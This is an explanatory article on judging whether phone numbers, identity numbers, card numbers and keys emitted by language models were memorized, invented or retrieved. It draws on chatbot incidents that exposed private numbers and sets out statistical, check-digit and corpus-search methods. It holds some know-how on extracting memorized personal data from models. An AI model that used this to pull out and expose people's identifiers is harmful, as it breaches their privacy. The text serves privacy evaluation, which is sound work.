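# Telling Memorized Identifiers from Invented Ones in Language Model Outputs

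## What "real", "recalled" and "invented" mean for an identifier

An identifier is a string in a fixed format that points to one person, account or object. Examples include phone numbers, email addresses, identity numbers, payment card numbers and access keys for online services. Identifiers can get into a language model's output in several ways. A *recalled* identifier is one the model produces because its training text contained that identifier. An *invented* identifier is one the model composes to fit the format, without depending on any such text. A *reconstructed* identifier is one the model derives from cues in the prompt, such as an email address built from a person's name and employer. A *retrieved* identifier is one the model copies, while answering, from a search result, a document or the conversation.

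A developer can respond to a recalled identifier by filtering the training data it came from. Filtering does not prevent invented identifiers, which may still belong to somebody because authorities and companies have assigned a large share of the possible numbers in some formats. Someone who gets a call because a model produced their phone number cannot tell whether the model recalled or invented it.

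### Three misdirected phone numbers

In June 2025 a British rail passenger asked Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, for the helpline of the train company TransPennine Express. Meta AI gave the number of a private citizen in Oxfordshire, who lived nearly 170 miles from the passenger, according to *Meta's AI Is Handing Out Random Phone Numbers to Strangers*. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, classes the event as a malfunction that breached the man's privacy. Meta replied that the number was public on his own website and shared its first five digits with the real helpline.

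Those two facts support different explanations. Most British numbers have eleven digits, counting the leading zero, so a model that got the helpline's first five digits right and made up the rest would have had a million possible endings and could have produced a stranger's number by accident. The number would then count as invented. But such an accident could produce any subscriber's number in the range, published or not. This man's number was on a public website, which is some evidence that the model recalled it or found the page through a web search. To determine which explanation is right, an evaluator would need a record of whether the assistant ran a search before answering, a check of the training data for the man's website, and many repeats of the question with search switched off.

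The assistant's own explanations are not reliable evidence of where the number came from. Fabbri reports in *Meta's Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake* that they repeatedly contradicted one another. Even a consistent explanation would have been weak evidence, because it would also be generated text, and a language model keeps no record of where its digits came from.

In March 2026 a software developer in Israel began to get customer service calls meant for a payment app, because Google's assistant Gemini was giving out his number as the app's support line. He searched for the number online and found that someone had posted it once, in 2015. Eileen Guo reported the case in MIT Technology Review in May 2026. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) is a notice about Guo's article, which has the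 same title and also covers the lab's research into how people can find personal information through chatbots.

Gizmodo (2026), in its account of Guo's article, describes the presence of personal data in training sets as the assumption behind such cases, and this has not been confirmed for the Israeli number. Gemini could have recalled the number from a single old post. *SoK*, a survey of memorization in language models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), includes information found in only a few documents among the things that models memorize. But many people have had their number posted online, so the holder of an accidentally invented number could often find an old post too, which makes such a post weaker evidence of recall than it looks. It would be more useful to know whether the post had anything to do with payments, whether the page was in Gemini's training data, whether Gemini fetched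 a page before answering, and what other numbers it gives when people ask the same question.

The best-documented of the three cases concerns a 39-year-old Spanish engineer. In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that the engineer received at least eight calls and messages from strangers between August and October 2026. They wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, a price for a laser treatment, a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes in Toledo or somewhere to have a car cleaned. The pharmacy's customer sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave the engineer's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Gemini Flash was also the source of most of the other contacts he could trace. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT had given the number, next to some Cyrillic text, to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work.

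The engineer has had the line since 2021 and suspects that a company held it before him. Experts disagree about why the assistants gave out his number. In *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up numbers that web pages associate with businesses, while José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that they may have generated the number without any commercial record behind it. His reason, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), is that models do not produce digits perfectly at random, so some combinations can keep coming up. Google also said the number might have been a hallucination. An ordinary Google search for it found nothing.

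The empty search makes retrieval less likely, though it could miss a page that writes the number with unusual spacing. It is only weak evidence against recall, because a training set can contain pages that are no longer online. Invention is harder to reconcile with the same number appearing in two companies' products. If each model drew evenly from a hundred million candidates, the second would match the first once in a hundred million tries, so invention requires both models to be strongly biased toward the same digits. They might be if the digits form a simple pattern of repeats or runs, but an old business directory in both training sets is a more plausible explanation. However, the ChatGPT evidence is one episode, and there is a selection effect, because of all the wrong numbers that chatbots give out, the few that recur are the ones whose holders notice and contact a newspaper. Someone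 would still have to check whether the digits form a pattern, find out who held the line before 2021, and repeat the shop queries on both models without web access.

Futurism describes an earlier, contrasting case in which strangers added Business Insider correspondent Rob Price to a WhatsApp group because Meta AI had given out his number as its own. Price's number had appeared in roughly 300 stories. With so many public copies, Meta AI could plausibly have recalled or retrieved the number, and it would be a strange coincidence if it had invented it.

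### Five questions inside "is it real?"

The word "hallucination" can describe both invented and recalled numbers. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish extrinsic hallucination, where the content was not in the training data (such as an invented phone number), from intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts the training data or the input (such as a number recalled from one shop's listing and attached to another shop). Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, calls the Spanish case a hallucination and attributes it to a number that entered the training data next to a word such as "pharmacy". This is consistent, since a recalled number can be a false answer, but a reader could easily take "hallucinated" to mean "made up".

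"Is the number real?" is just as slippery, because it runs together five questions:

1. Does the string fit the format? A phone number needs the right length and a valid prefix. A card number also needs a correct check digit, a digit computed from the others so that typing errors show up.
2. Is it issued, meaning that the responsible authority or company has assigned it to a real holder?
3. Was it in the training data?
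4. Would the model have emitted it, with about the same probability, if the training data had not contained it?
5. Does it belong to the person or business that the answer names?

The answers come apart in almost every combination.

| Emitted identifier | Fits format | Issued | In training data | As likely without that record | Belongs to the party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own number, recalled | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
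| A closed shop's number, recalled, now a stranger's line | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A dummy access key, recalled from a programming manual | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| An invented number that a stranger holds | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| An invented number that nobody holds | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| An invented number that some training document also contains | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
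| A work email address reconstructed from name and employer | yes | yes | either | yes | yes |
| A fraudster's "helpline" copied from a live web page | yes | yes | either | yes | no |

Every row passes the format test, so a well-formed string is evidence only that the model has learned the format. The fourth question separates recalled identifiers from invented ones. It is counterfactual because it concerns a model trained without the identifier, which usually does not exist. Hartmann and colleagues describe the corresponding experiment. An evaluator first tries to extract a missing detail of a record from the model, then tries the same on a second model trained on the same data without that record. If the first attempt succeeds and the second fails, this is evidence that the first model had memorized the detail. For an identifier, the evaluator has to remove every document that contains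 it, because the second model may otherwise learn it from a remaining copy.

Hartmann and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to arrive at a personal identifier or a social security number through hallucination or reasoning. This argument is strong when the digits are random and the target is fixed in advance. If the evaluator already has one named person's nine-digit number, a blind guess over all nine-digit strings has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching it. The argument fails for the three incidents, where the evaluator starts with the model's output and asks whether the number belongs to anyone. Every issued number then counts as a hit, so chance matches can be common. The argument is also weak for email addresses, since many employers build them from names by a rule.

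### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model selects one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore generates a phone number in several steps, each depending on the digits already in place.

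The probability that the model gives to a whole string is the product of these step probabilities. Because products of small numbers are unwieldy, researchers take logarithms and add them up. For a string *s* made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ after a prompt *x*, the *log-likelihood* is

log p(*s* | *x*) = log p(*t*₁ | *x*) + log p(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log p(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

A string's log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a likelier string. Suppose a model writes a nine-digit number as three tokens of three digits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the thousand options at each step, the number has a probability of one in a billion and a log-likelihood of about −20.7, using natural logarithms. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the number comes out 73% of the time and its log-likelihood is about −0.3. A model may also give 0.9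 to a familiar first token and spread its probability evenly over the options for the other two, for a total of about −13.9. The Oxfordshire number would look like this if the model had learned the helpline's opening digits in training and made up the rest. Only the step-by-step values would show this, because many different patterns have the same sum.

The fourth question can now be stated as the difference between the identifier's log-likelihood under the actual model and its log-likelihood under a model trained without it. In the example, a rise from −20.7 to −0.3 means that the training record made the number about 700 million times as likely. A record might also raise a number's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, a millionfold increase, and the model would still seldom print it. Because the difference is a matter of degree, the threshold for recall is a convention,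 and an evaluator should state it.

How the software selects tokens also affects what an evaluator sees. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which are often adjusted first. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt will normally give the same number every time, even if the model assigned nearly equal probability to thousands of numbers, so repetition doesn't show that the number was memorized. Under sampling, the same model would give different numbers across runs. Hartmann and colleagues note that the decoding method can influence how much a model hallucinates, and that the wording of the prompt changes how much memorized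 text comes out. A result about one number therefore holds for a particular prompt and decoding method.

### Excluding retrieval

This section concerns what the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters set during training, make likely. Many chatbots also search the web and put passages from the results in the model's input before it answers. If a phone number is in the input, the model can easily copy it and will give it a probability near one, whether or not the number was in the training data. Log-likelihoods and repeated answers then reflect the search result and can't be used to tell whether the model memorized the number.

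Retrieved numbers can also be wrong. Petrini, whom Rueda quotes, mentions that Google's AI summaries have displayed false customer service numbers that fraudsters had placed on the web. Such a number is issued, since the fraudster answers it, and a live page connects it with the company. An evaluator who overlooked the search step might wrongly report it as a leak from training data or as an invention.

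The evaluator therefore has to rule out retrieval first. The cleanest way is to query the model through an API with search and other tools switched off, in a new conversation, with no uploaded files and no stored memory of earlier chats. If only the finished product is available, a log of its searches helps, but a missing citation doesn't rule out retrieval, because the product may use a page without citing it. With search off, the evaluator is no longer testing quite the same system that produced the original answer. If the number disappears, retrieval becomes the leading explanation, but a changed model version or random sampling could also be responsible. If the number keeps appearing without search, it must come from the weights or the prompt.

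### What an evaluator can get at

An evaluator's access determines which of the five questions they can answer. With *text only*, which is what any member of the public has, the evaluator can check the format, look the number up and ask the same thing many times. The engineer in Spain had less than this, only a handful of screenshots from strangers. Text alone also tends to understate memorization. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an output filter can hide a memorized string without removing it from the weights, and that a failed extraction may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

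*Token probabilities* let an evaluator compute log-likelihoods and see at which digit the model becomes uncertain. Some commercial interfaces return them only for the few most likely tokens at each step, which is enough to examine a number to which the model assigns high probability but often not enough to score an arbitrary one. Access to the *weights* lets an evaluator score any string under any prompt, bypass filters outside the model and examine the internal computation.

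Someone with access to the *training data* can answer the third question by searching it, within the limits of the search. Having the weights doesn't guarantee this access, since developers often publish a model's weights but keep its data private. Even with both, the fourth question stays open in principle, because the model might have composed the number even if it appears in the data.

Only *control of training* addresses that question directly. The evaluator trains one model with the record and another without it, or plants artificial records in the training data and measures what the model retains. Because two training runs also differ in random details, the evaluator has to compare log-likelihoods or many samples, preferably over several runs, rather than a single pair of answers. Almost no one but the developer can afford to do this with the largest models. Researchers usually run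 such experiments on smaller models, and the results may not carry over to a product like Gemini.

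## How often an invented number is real by chance

Suppose a model emits a nine-digit number and an evaluator finds it in the Social Security registry. The match is good evidence of recall only if invented numbers seldom appear there. How often they do depends mainly on *issuance density*, the share of format-valid identifiers that the issuer has assigned to a holder. More than half of all valid Social Security numbers have been assigned, so a match is weak evidence. So few of the possible access keys have been issued that a single match can be close to conclusive.

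### How full each format is

A US Social Security number has a three-digit area number, a two-digit group number, a four-digit serial number and no check digit. The Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* rules out area numbers 000, 666 and 900 to 999, group 00 and serial 0000. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999 valid numbers, or about 889 million. *Will we ever run out of Social Security numbers?* (Nguyen, 2023) reports the agency's count from March 2023, when about 531 million numbers had been assigned and 358 million were left, so 60% of valid numbers had been assigned. The agency issued 6.9 million numbers in 2023, according to its *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2024* (2024). At that pace, the share assigned would be nearly 63% by the end of 2026. The agency doesn't reassign the numbers of the dead, so many issued numbers have no living holder.

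A US phone number has ten digits and no check digit. It starts with a three-digit area code, and the next three digits identify a block of 10,000 numbers. The FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026) covers the 1.787 billion numbers that carriers held at the end of 2024. Carriers had assigned 1.038 billion of these (58.1%) to customers. (The report's highlights give 53.1%, which does not match its table.) Mobile carriers had assigned 79.7% of their numbers, but rural carriers that report separately had assigned 9.2%.

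These percentages leave out blocks that no carrier holds. Neither the area code nor the block code can start with 0 or 1, so about 6.4 billion ten-digit strings are well formed, and only 16% of those are assigned US numbers. A model that has learned real area codes and blocks will produce a subscriber's number far more often than one that picks ten digits at random. Carriers can also give a disconnected number to someone else, after holding it back for at most 90 days if it was residential or up to a year if it belonged to a business.

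Payment card numbers usually have 16 digits. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a Malaysian test set for tools that remove personal data, in which each fake card number has a prefix and length that suit the card scheme and a last digit that satisfies the Luhn check explained below. There are 10¹⁵ 16-digit strings that pass this check, so even ten billion issued cards would match only one in 100,000 of them. But issued cards cluster, because the leading digits identify the issuer. An eight-digit issuer prefix leaves seven free digits and a check digit, which makes ten million possible cards. If a bank has issued two million cards under one prefix, a fifth of the Luhn-valid numbers that a model invents with that prefix will match issued cards.

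An international bank account number, or IBAN, consists of a country code, two check digits and a domestic account number whose length depends on the country. Software checks an IBAN by moving the first four characters to the end, replacing each letter with a number (A becomes 10, Z becomes 35) and dividing the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1, which happens by chance about once in 97 tries. A Swiss IBAN has 17 characters after the check digits. If these are all digits, a billion accounts would fill one in a hundred million of the possible numbers, although bank codes make real accounts cluster here too.

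Some countries build a birth date into the identity number. *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues, 2024) works with the Norwegian version, which has eleven digits. The first six encode the date, the next three distinguish people with the same birth date, and the last two are check digits based on remainders after division by 11. A remainder calculation can produce a 10, which does not fit in one digit, so only about 826 of the 1,000 three-digit combinations are usable for each date. A century of dates therefore gives about 30 million valid numbers. If eight million people have held one, those numbers make up roughly a quarter of the valid numbers but fewer than one in ten thousand of all eleven-digit strings. The quarter is the relevant figure for a model that has learned to write plausible birth dates and correct check digits.

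Access keys for online services often have a short fixed prefix followed by a long random part. If the random part is forty letters and digits, with upper and lower case treated as different, it has about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible values. A company that had issued a trillion such keys would have used fewer than one in 10⁵⁹ of those values.

| Identifier | Length and fixed parts | Random strings that pass the check | Issuance density |
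|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 9 digits, some values excluded | no check digit | about 60% |
| US phone number | 10 digits, area code and block code | no check digit | 58% of carrier-held numbers, 16% of well-formed ones |
| Payment card | usually 16 digits, issuer prefix | 1 in 10 | 0.001% overall, possibly 20% under a busy prefix |
| Swiss IBAN | 21 characters, country and bank codes | 1 in 97 | one in 100 million |
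| Norwegian identity number | 11 digits, birth date | 1 in 121 | about a quarter |
| Access key | prefix and 40 random characters | depends on the company | practically zero |

The first two densities come from official counts. The other four follow from the numbers of holders assumed above, and an evaluator with better figures should use those instead.

Researchers who need fake identifiers also have to consider how likely each type is to be real by chance. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) used 60 invented Swiss people in its tests. Each had a social insurance number with a wrong check digit and an IBAN starting with CH00, which is never valid, so neither could belong to a real person. The testers invented no phone numbers, because a random Swiss number could belong to a subscriber. A failed check is better evidence than a passed one because it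 rules out that the identifier was correctly issued.

### The chance-match rule

Suppose a reference set, such as an issuer's registry, a training corpus or a single person's number, contains a fraction *d* of all valid identifiers. If a model invents an identifier at random, with every valid value equally likely, the probability that it is in the set is *d*. If the model invents *n* identifiers this way, the expected number of matches is *n* × *d*. When the set is one Social Security number chosen in advance, *d* is one in 889 million.

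With the whole registry as the reference set, *d* is about 0.6, so about 60 of every 100 invented Social Security numbers will be issued ones. If 60% of a model's numbers were issued, that would match the rate for random digits. The rule also applies to fake numbers generated by software. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in systems of several AI agents, uses synthetic Social Security numbers with valid area numbers and phone numbers with real area codes. If the software draws the remaining digits uniformly at random, more than half of these Social Security numbers are issued.

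A training corpus works the same way. If a corpus contains 50 million of the billion possible nine-digit strings, *d* is 5%, and a model that invents 1,000 nine-digit numbers will produce about 50 that are in the corpus. The count would usually fall between 36 and 64. An order number or a part number in the corpus counts as a match just as an identity number does. A search that also accepts nine digits inside a longer run raises *d* further, since a 16-digit number contains eight nine-digit strings.

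Chance matches quickly become rare as identifiers get longer. A random ten-digit number has a 0.5% chance of matching one of fifty million distinct ten-digit strings. With the same number of 16-digit strings, a random 16-digit number has a one in 200 million chance.

When *d* is known, an evaluator can subtract the chance matches. If a share *m* of the emitted numbers is recalled and the search always finds those, the matching share *f* will be

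*f* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *d*, and so *m* = (*f* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

If 120 of 1,000 numbers match and chance alone would produce 50 matches, an estimated (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 7.4%, of the numbers were recalled. Any measured share of emitted identifiers found in the training data needs this correction before it can count as a rate of recall.

### Weighing a single match

The rule gives an average over many numbers. For one number, Bayes' rule turns the odds of recall before the search into the odds after it:

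odds of recall after a match = odds of recall before × P(match | recalled) / P(match | invented).

If the search covers the whole training corpus, a recalled number is certain to match, and a uniformly invented one matches with probability *d*. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the number was recalled by 1/*d*. The odds before the search must be estimated separately, for example from the model's record on similar prompts. Each corpus in the table below contains 50 million distinct strings of the relevant length. The registry row assumes that every recalled number has been issued.

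| Match | *d* | Factor 1/*d* | Probability of recall, if 1% before | If 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number in the registry | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 16% |
| Nine digits in a corpus | 0.05 | 20 | 17% | 69% |
| Ten digits in a corpus | 0.005 | 200 | 67% | 96% |
| Sixteen digits in a corpus | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 200 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A failed search makes it less likely that the model recalled the number, and how much less depends on how thorough the search is. If the search would find every recalled number, a failure rules out recall. If it misses a fifth of recalled numbers because of odd spacing or missing files, a failure only reduces the odds of recall to about a fifth of what they were.

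*SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that swaps personal details in prompts for realistic substitutes. For US bank routing numbers, the tool computes nine digits *d*₀ to *d*₈ for which 3(*d*₀ + *d*₃ + *d*₆) + 7(*d*₁ + *d*₄ + *d*₇) + (*d*₂ + *d*₅ + *d*₈) is a multiple of ten. The paper's table of examples gives 021000021, which is a routing number of JPMorgan Chase. A hundred million strings satisfy the formula and banks use only some tens of thousands of them, so a random one would match a real routing number less than one time in a thousand. A person or program probably copied a familiar number into the table.

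For a random 40-character key, 1/*d* is so large that no reasonable starting odds could outweigh it. But this assumes that models invent keys uniformly, which is doubtful. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked several models for passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same 16-character password in 18 of 50 separate conversations. At that rate, two conversations would both produce this password about 13% of the time. Irregular estimated the unpredictability of the model's passwords at 27 bits, roughly that of a uniform choice among 130 million strings. Sixteen truly random characters would have had 98 bits. Irregular also found that an AI agent had written code containing an invented access key whose random-looking part strictly alternated digits and letters.

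Invented secrets end up online. Irregular searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for fragments typical of model-made passwords and found dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions. If a model emits a key that is also in a public file, the file's owner may have got the key from the same model. In that case the match isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't show that the model learned the key from the file. The evaluator should check whether the file is older than the model and ask the company that issues such keys whether it ever issued this one.

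### Estimating the recalled share from check digits

Check digits can be used to estimate, without a reference set, how many numbers in a batch are recalled. The best-known example is the Luhn check on payment cards. For a 16-digit number, the check doubles every other digit, starting with the first on the left. If doubling gives a two-digit result, its digits are added together, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. The number passes if the sum of all sixteen values is a multiple of ten. In 4242 4242 4242 4242, a dummy card number that programmers use for testing, each 4 becomes 8 and each 2 stays the same. The eight pairs add up to 80, so the number passes. If the last digit were 3, the total would be 81 and the number would fail.

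The doubling step turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different. So for any fifteen digits, exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the number pass, and a random number passes one time in ten. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) proves the general version, that when the digits are uniformly random, the chance of passing is one in ten no matter how many of them are known, as long as at least one is unknown. A model that recalls a bank's prefix, or even fifteen digits of a real card, and draws the rest at random therefore has the same chance of passing as a model that draws all sixteen at random.

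Now suppose that a share *m* of a batch is recalled and the rest is invented. If all the recalled numbers pass and a tenth of the invented ones do, the batch's pass rate *p* is

*p* = *m* + 0.1 × (1 − *m*) = 0.1 + 0.9 × *m*, and so *m* = (*p* − 0.1) / 0.9.

A pass rate of 0.28 gives *m* = 0.2, meaning the model recalled one number in five. With 100 numbers in the batch, a recalled share from 10% to 30% is plausible given sampling error alone. With 1,000 independent numbers, the range narrows to 17% to 23%. For another scheme, the evaluator replaces 0.1 with that scheme's chance pass rate *c* and 0.9 with 1 − *c*. The method doesn't work for Social Security or US phone numbers, which have no check digit.

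This estimate is calculated from assumptions and is not a validated test. One assumption is that the model makes no errors in the numbers it recalls. If it gets one digit of a real card number wrong, the result always fails the check, which makes the estimate too low. The formula also can't identify which passing numbers were recalled. In the example, 28 of 100 numbers pass, including 8 invented ones that pass by chance.

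Behjati and colleagues produced a batch of identity numbers with no detectable recall. They trained a small neural network on about 85,000 synthetic registry records and had it generate new ones. Of the 20,772 distinct identity numbers in the output, 169 were valid, and about 172 would be expected by chance. If the numbers in the training records were themselves valid, the estimated share of recalled numbers is therefore zero, and the true share is at most about 0.1%. Nearly 99% of the generated numbers contained real calendar dates and failed only on the check digits, so the network had learned the rest of the format well.

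### Whether models compute check digits

The other large assumption is that an invented number passes only by chance. If a model works out the correct check digit for a number it invents, the number will pass and the formula will count it as recalled. In the worked example, a pass rate of 0.28 could mean either that the model recalled a fifth of the numbers or that it invented all of them and worked out the check digit for a fifth.

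Networks trained only on examples do badly at separating valid numbers from invalid ones. The one that Behjati and colleagues trained performed at chance, but it was tiny by current standards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained small networks on larger sets of examples, with 10.2 million card-style numbers per run. Accuracy stayed between 49.3% and 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Their partial explanation is that no incomplete set of digits carries any information about validity, so a network that has learned part of the rule gets almost no signal about how to improve.

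The training data of large language models also includes explanations of the Luhn check, and current models can implement such rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made up ten new check-digit schemes with random multipliers and tables. For each scheme, they asked a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 to write a Python program that set the weights of a small network directly, without training. All ten networks were correct on every possible input. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded with nine. The schemes were new, so the models could not have recalled the answers. But the experiment did not test whether a model can produce the right last digit while writing out a card number, which is a different task from writing a program.

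*AI-rithmetic* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It tested leading models on adding two long numbers and writing only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually computed the sum with a short script. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a Luhn total needs only a running sum of small values, without long carries, so the result doesn't justify assuming that a current model passes at 10%. It suggests that the pass rate may depend heavily on whether the model can run code or reason at length before answering.

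An evaluator can measure how often invented card numbers pass the check-digit test by asking the same model, with the same settings, for numbers under a prefix that no issuer uses. Code execution should be off for both this batch and the original one. Recalled real cards can't raise the pass rate under an unused prefix, so a rate well above 10% would indicate that the model computes check digits or has learned fakes that pass. If the model treats real and unused prefixes alike, the measured rate can replace 0.1 in the formula.

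The many fake numbers that software generates are a further complication. The card numbers in *AgentLeak*, *SurrogateShield* and *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* all pass the Luhn check by design. If such datasets end up in a model's training data, the model can recall a card number that passes every format test but has never belonged to anyone.

### Uneven inventions and placeholders

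Models don't invent numbers uniformly, which affects both the chance-match rule and the check-digit estimate. The exact chance of a match is the sum, over every identifier in the reference set, of the probability that the model invents it. This equals *d* only if the model is, on average, as likely to invent a given issued number as a given unissued one. A model trained on real text is usually more likely to invent numbers in the crowded parts of a format.

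The chance that an invented Social Security number is real depends on its first digits. Nguyen explains that before 2011 the area number, which is the first three digits, depended on geography. Oregon had 540 to 544, for instance, and Pennsylvania had 159 to 211. The Social Security Administration issued no numbers starting with 8 until it changed the system. It has issued roughly 90 million numbers since, judging by its annual figures. If it drew these evenly from all the unused numbers, it has now assigned about a fifth of those starting with 8, compared with about two thirds of the other valid numbers. An invented number with an old Pennsylvania prefix is therefore more likely to be real than one that starts with 8. Phone numbers also vary by prefix. By the FCC's count, carriers had assigned 77% of their numbers in the District of Columbia and 36% in South Dakota.

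To allow for this, an evaluator can measure a local baseline. They keep the area code and block code of each phone number the model emitted, replace the last four digits with random ones, and look up the altered numbers in the same reference set. The share of altered numbers found there estimates *d* for the prefixes the model uses. The baseline corrects for popular prefixes but not for popular endings such as 1234 or 0000.

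Patterned numbers also distort the check-digit estimate. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *I thought CHAT GPT wasnt supposed to do this?*, a user shared a list of "valid" card numbers from ChatGPT. Six of the eight different numbers are counting sequences such as 1234 5678 9012 3456, and all six fail the Luhn check. The 4242 number from the worked example and 5555 5555 5555 4444 pass, but both are dummy cards for testing payment software, so no cardholder's data leaked. The formula would give a recalled share of 17%. Eight numbers are far too few for an estimate, but ChatGPT very probably did recall the two dummy numbers, since both are common in programming manuals.

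The most famous placeholder of this kind is the Social Security number 078-05-1120. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*, a wallet manufacturer in 1938 included a sample card in its wallets with the real number of an executive's secretary. Many buyers adopted the number as their own, although the card was marked "specimen". The agency later voided the number, but it fits the format and many web pages discuss it. A model that outputs it is almost certainly recalling it, and an evaluator who searches the training data will find it there.

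North America's numbering plan reserves the phone numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code for fiction, and Britain's regulator reserves ranges for television and radio drama. A model may recall one of these numbers from a script, or it may have learned that made-up numbers look like that. Either way, the number belongs to nobody, so an evaluator should remove known placeholders, test card numbers and sample keys from a batch before estimating how much personal data the model recalls, and report them separately.

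## Looking an identifier up in registries, on the web and in training data

The most direct way to check an emitted identifier is to look for it in an issuer's registry, on the web or in the training data. Even a match in the training data doesn't prove that the model recalled the identifier. Published hit rates range from under 2%, for email addresses written by one model, to over 85%, for ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain personal data. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers prompted the models and where they searched.

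### The lookup, step by step

Suppose a model gives a bakery's phone number as (202) 555-0142, which is in the range reserved for fiction. The evaluator first extracts the number from the answer. A program can do this by matching a pattern, such as groups of three, three and four digits with optional brackets, spaces, dots or hyphens between them. Patterns miss unusual spellings, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, also had a language model look for personal data in the outputs, which helps find email addresses with "at" and "dot" written as words. The program should scan only the model's text, or it will attribute to the model numbers that the user typed.

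The evaluator then normalizes the candidates by converting them all to one form. For US phone numbers this is usually the ten digits without punctuation or country code, and for email addresses it is lower case. The corpus needs the same treatment. The evaluator can run the pattern over the whole corpus once and store every number it finds in normalized form. If that takes too much computation, they have to search for each common format separately, and even a US number has many, such as 2025550142, 202-555-0142, 202.555.0142, (202) 555-0142 and +1 202 555 0142. If the evaluator misses the format that the training document used, a recalled number will look invented.

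Normalizing lets the evaluator remove duplicates. If a model writes the same phone number in 20 of 5,000 answers, that number should count as one identifier, because counting it 20 times would let a single popular helpline dominate the hit rate. The evaluator should still record the number of repeats as a different kind of evidence.

When it searches, the program should reject matches that are part of a longer run of digits. It should also search for numbers with the same area code and block code but random endings, to estimate how often numbers in that block match by chance.

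Finally, someone has to read the text around each hit. If every document lists the number for a hardware store, the model attached it to the wrong business, though it may have recalled the number itself. If the only hit is in a programming tutorial, the number is probably a placeholder. If the documents list the number for the bakery, the answer was correct, at least when the documents were written.

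### How an index searches trillions of tokens

Searching a training corpus from start to finish for each identifier would take too long, so evaluators index it in advance. One kind of index is a table that counts every *n-gram*, a run of *n* consecutive tokens, but such tables quickly become too large as *n* grows. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the table of five-token runs for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes, and a phone number can take up ten tokens or more.

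Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a *suffix array* instead. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For the text 550515, with each digit as one token, the sorted list looks like this:

| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0515 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 50515 | 2 |
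| 5 | 515 | 4 |
| 6 | 550515 | 1 |

Each occurrence of a string in the text is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts these suffixes together in one block. The suffixes that start with 5 have ranks 3 to 6, so the text contains four fives. To find each end of the block, the program compares the string with the suffix in the middle of the list, works out which half contains that end, and repeats the search in that half. With five trillion suffixes, this takes about 43 steps for each end.

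Liu, Min and colleagues indexed four public corpora totaling five trillion tokens. Each index takes seven bytes of disk space per token. The 1.4-trillion-token corpus took about two days to index on one large machine. On that corpus, the engine counts the occurrences of a string of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Infini-gram stores the corpus as tokens, so a search can miss a number that the corpus contains. Some models' tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, group digits in threes from the left. They split 2025550142 into 202, 555, 014 and 2. With the country code 1 in front, the same number becomes 120, 255, 501 and 42, and a search for the first sequence misses the second. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index of the text's raw bytes, which doesn't depend on token boundaries. The index uses a compressed structure called an FM-index, which can count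 a string's occurrences, locate them and reconstruct the surrounding text. A search for the bare digits still won't find 202-555-0142, because the punctuation has to match.

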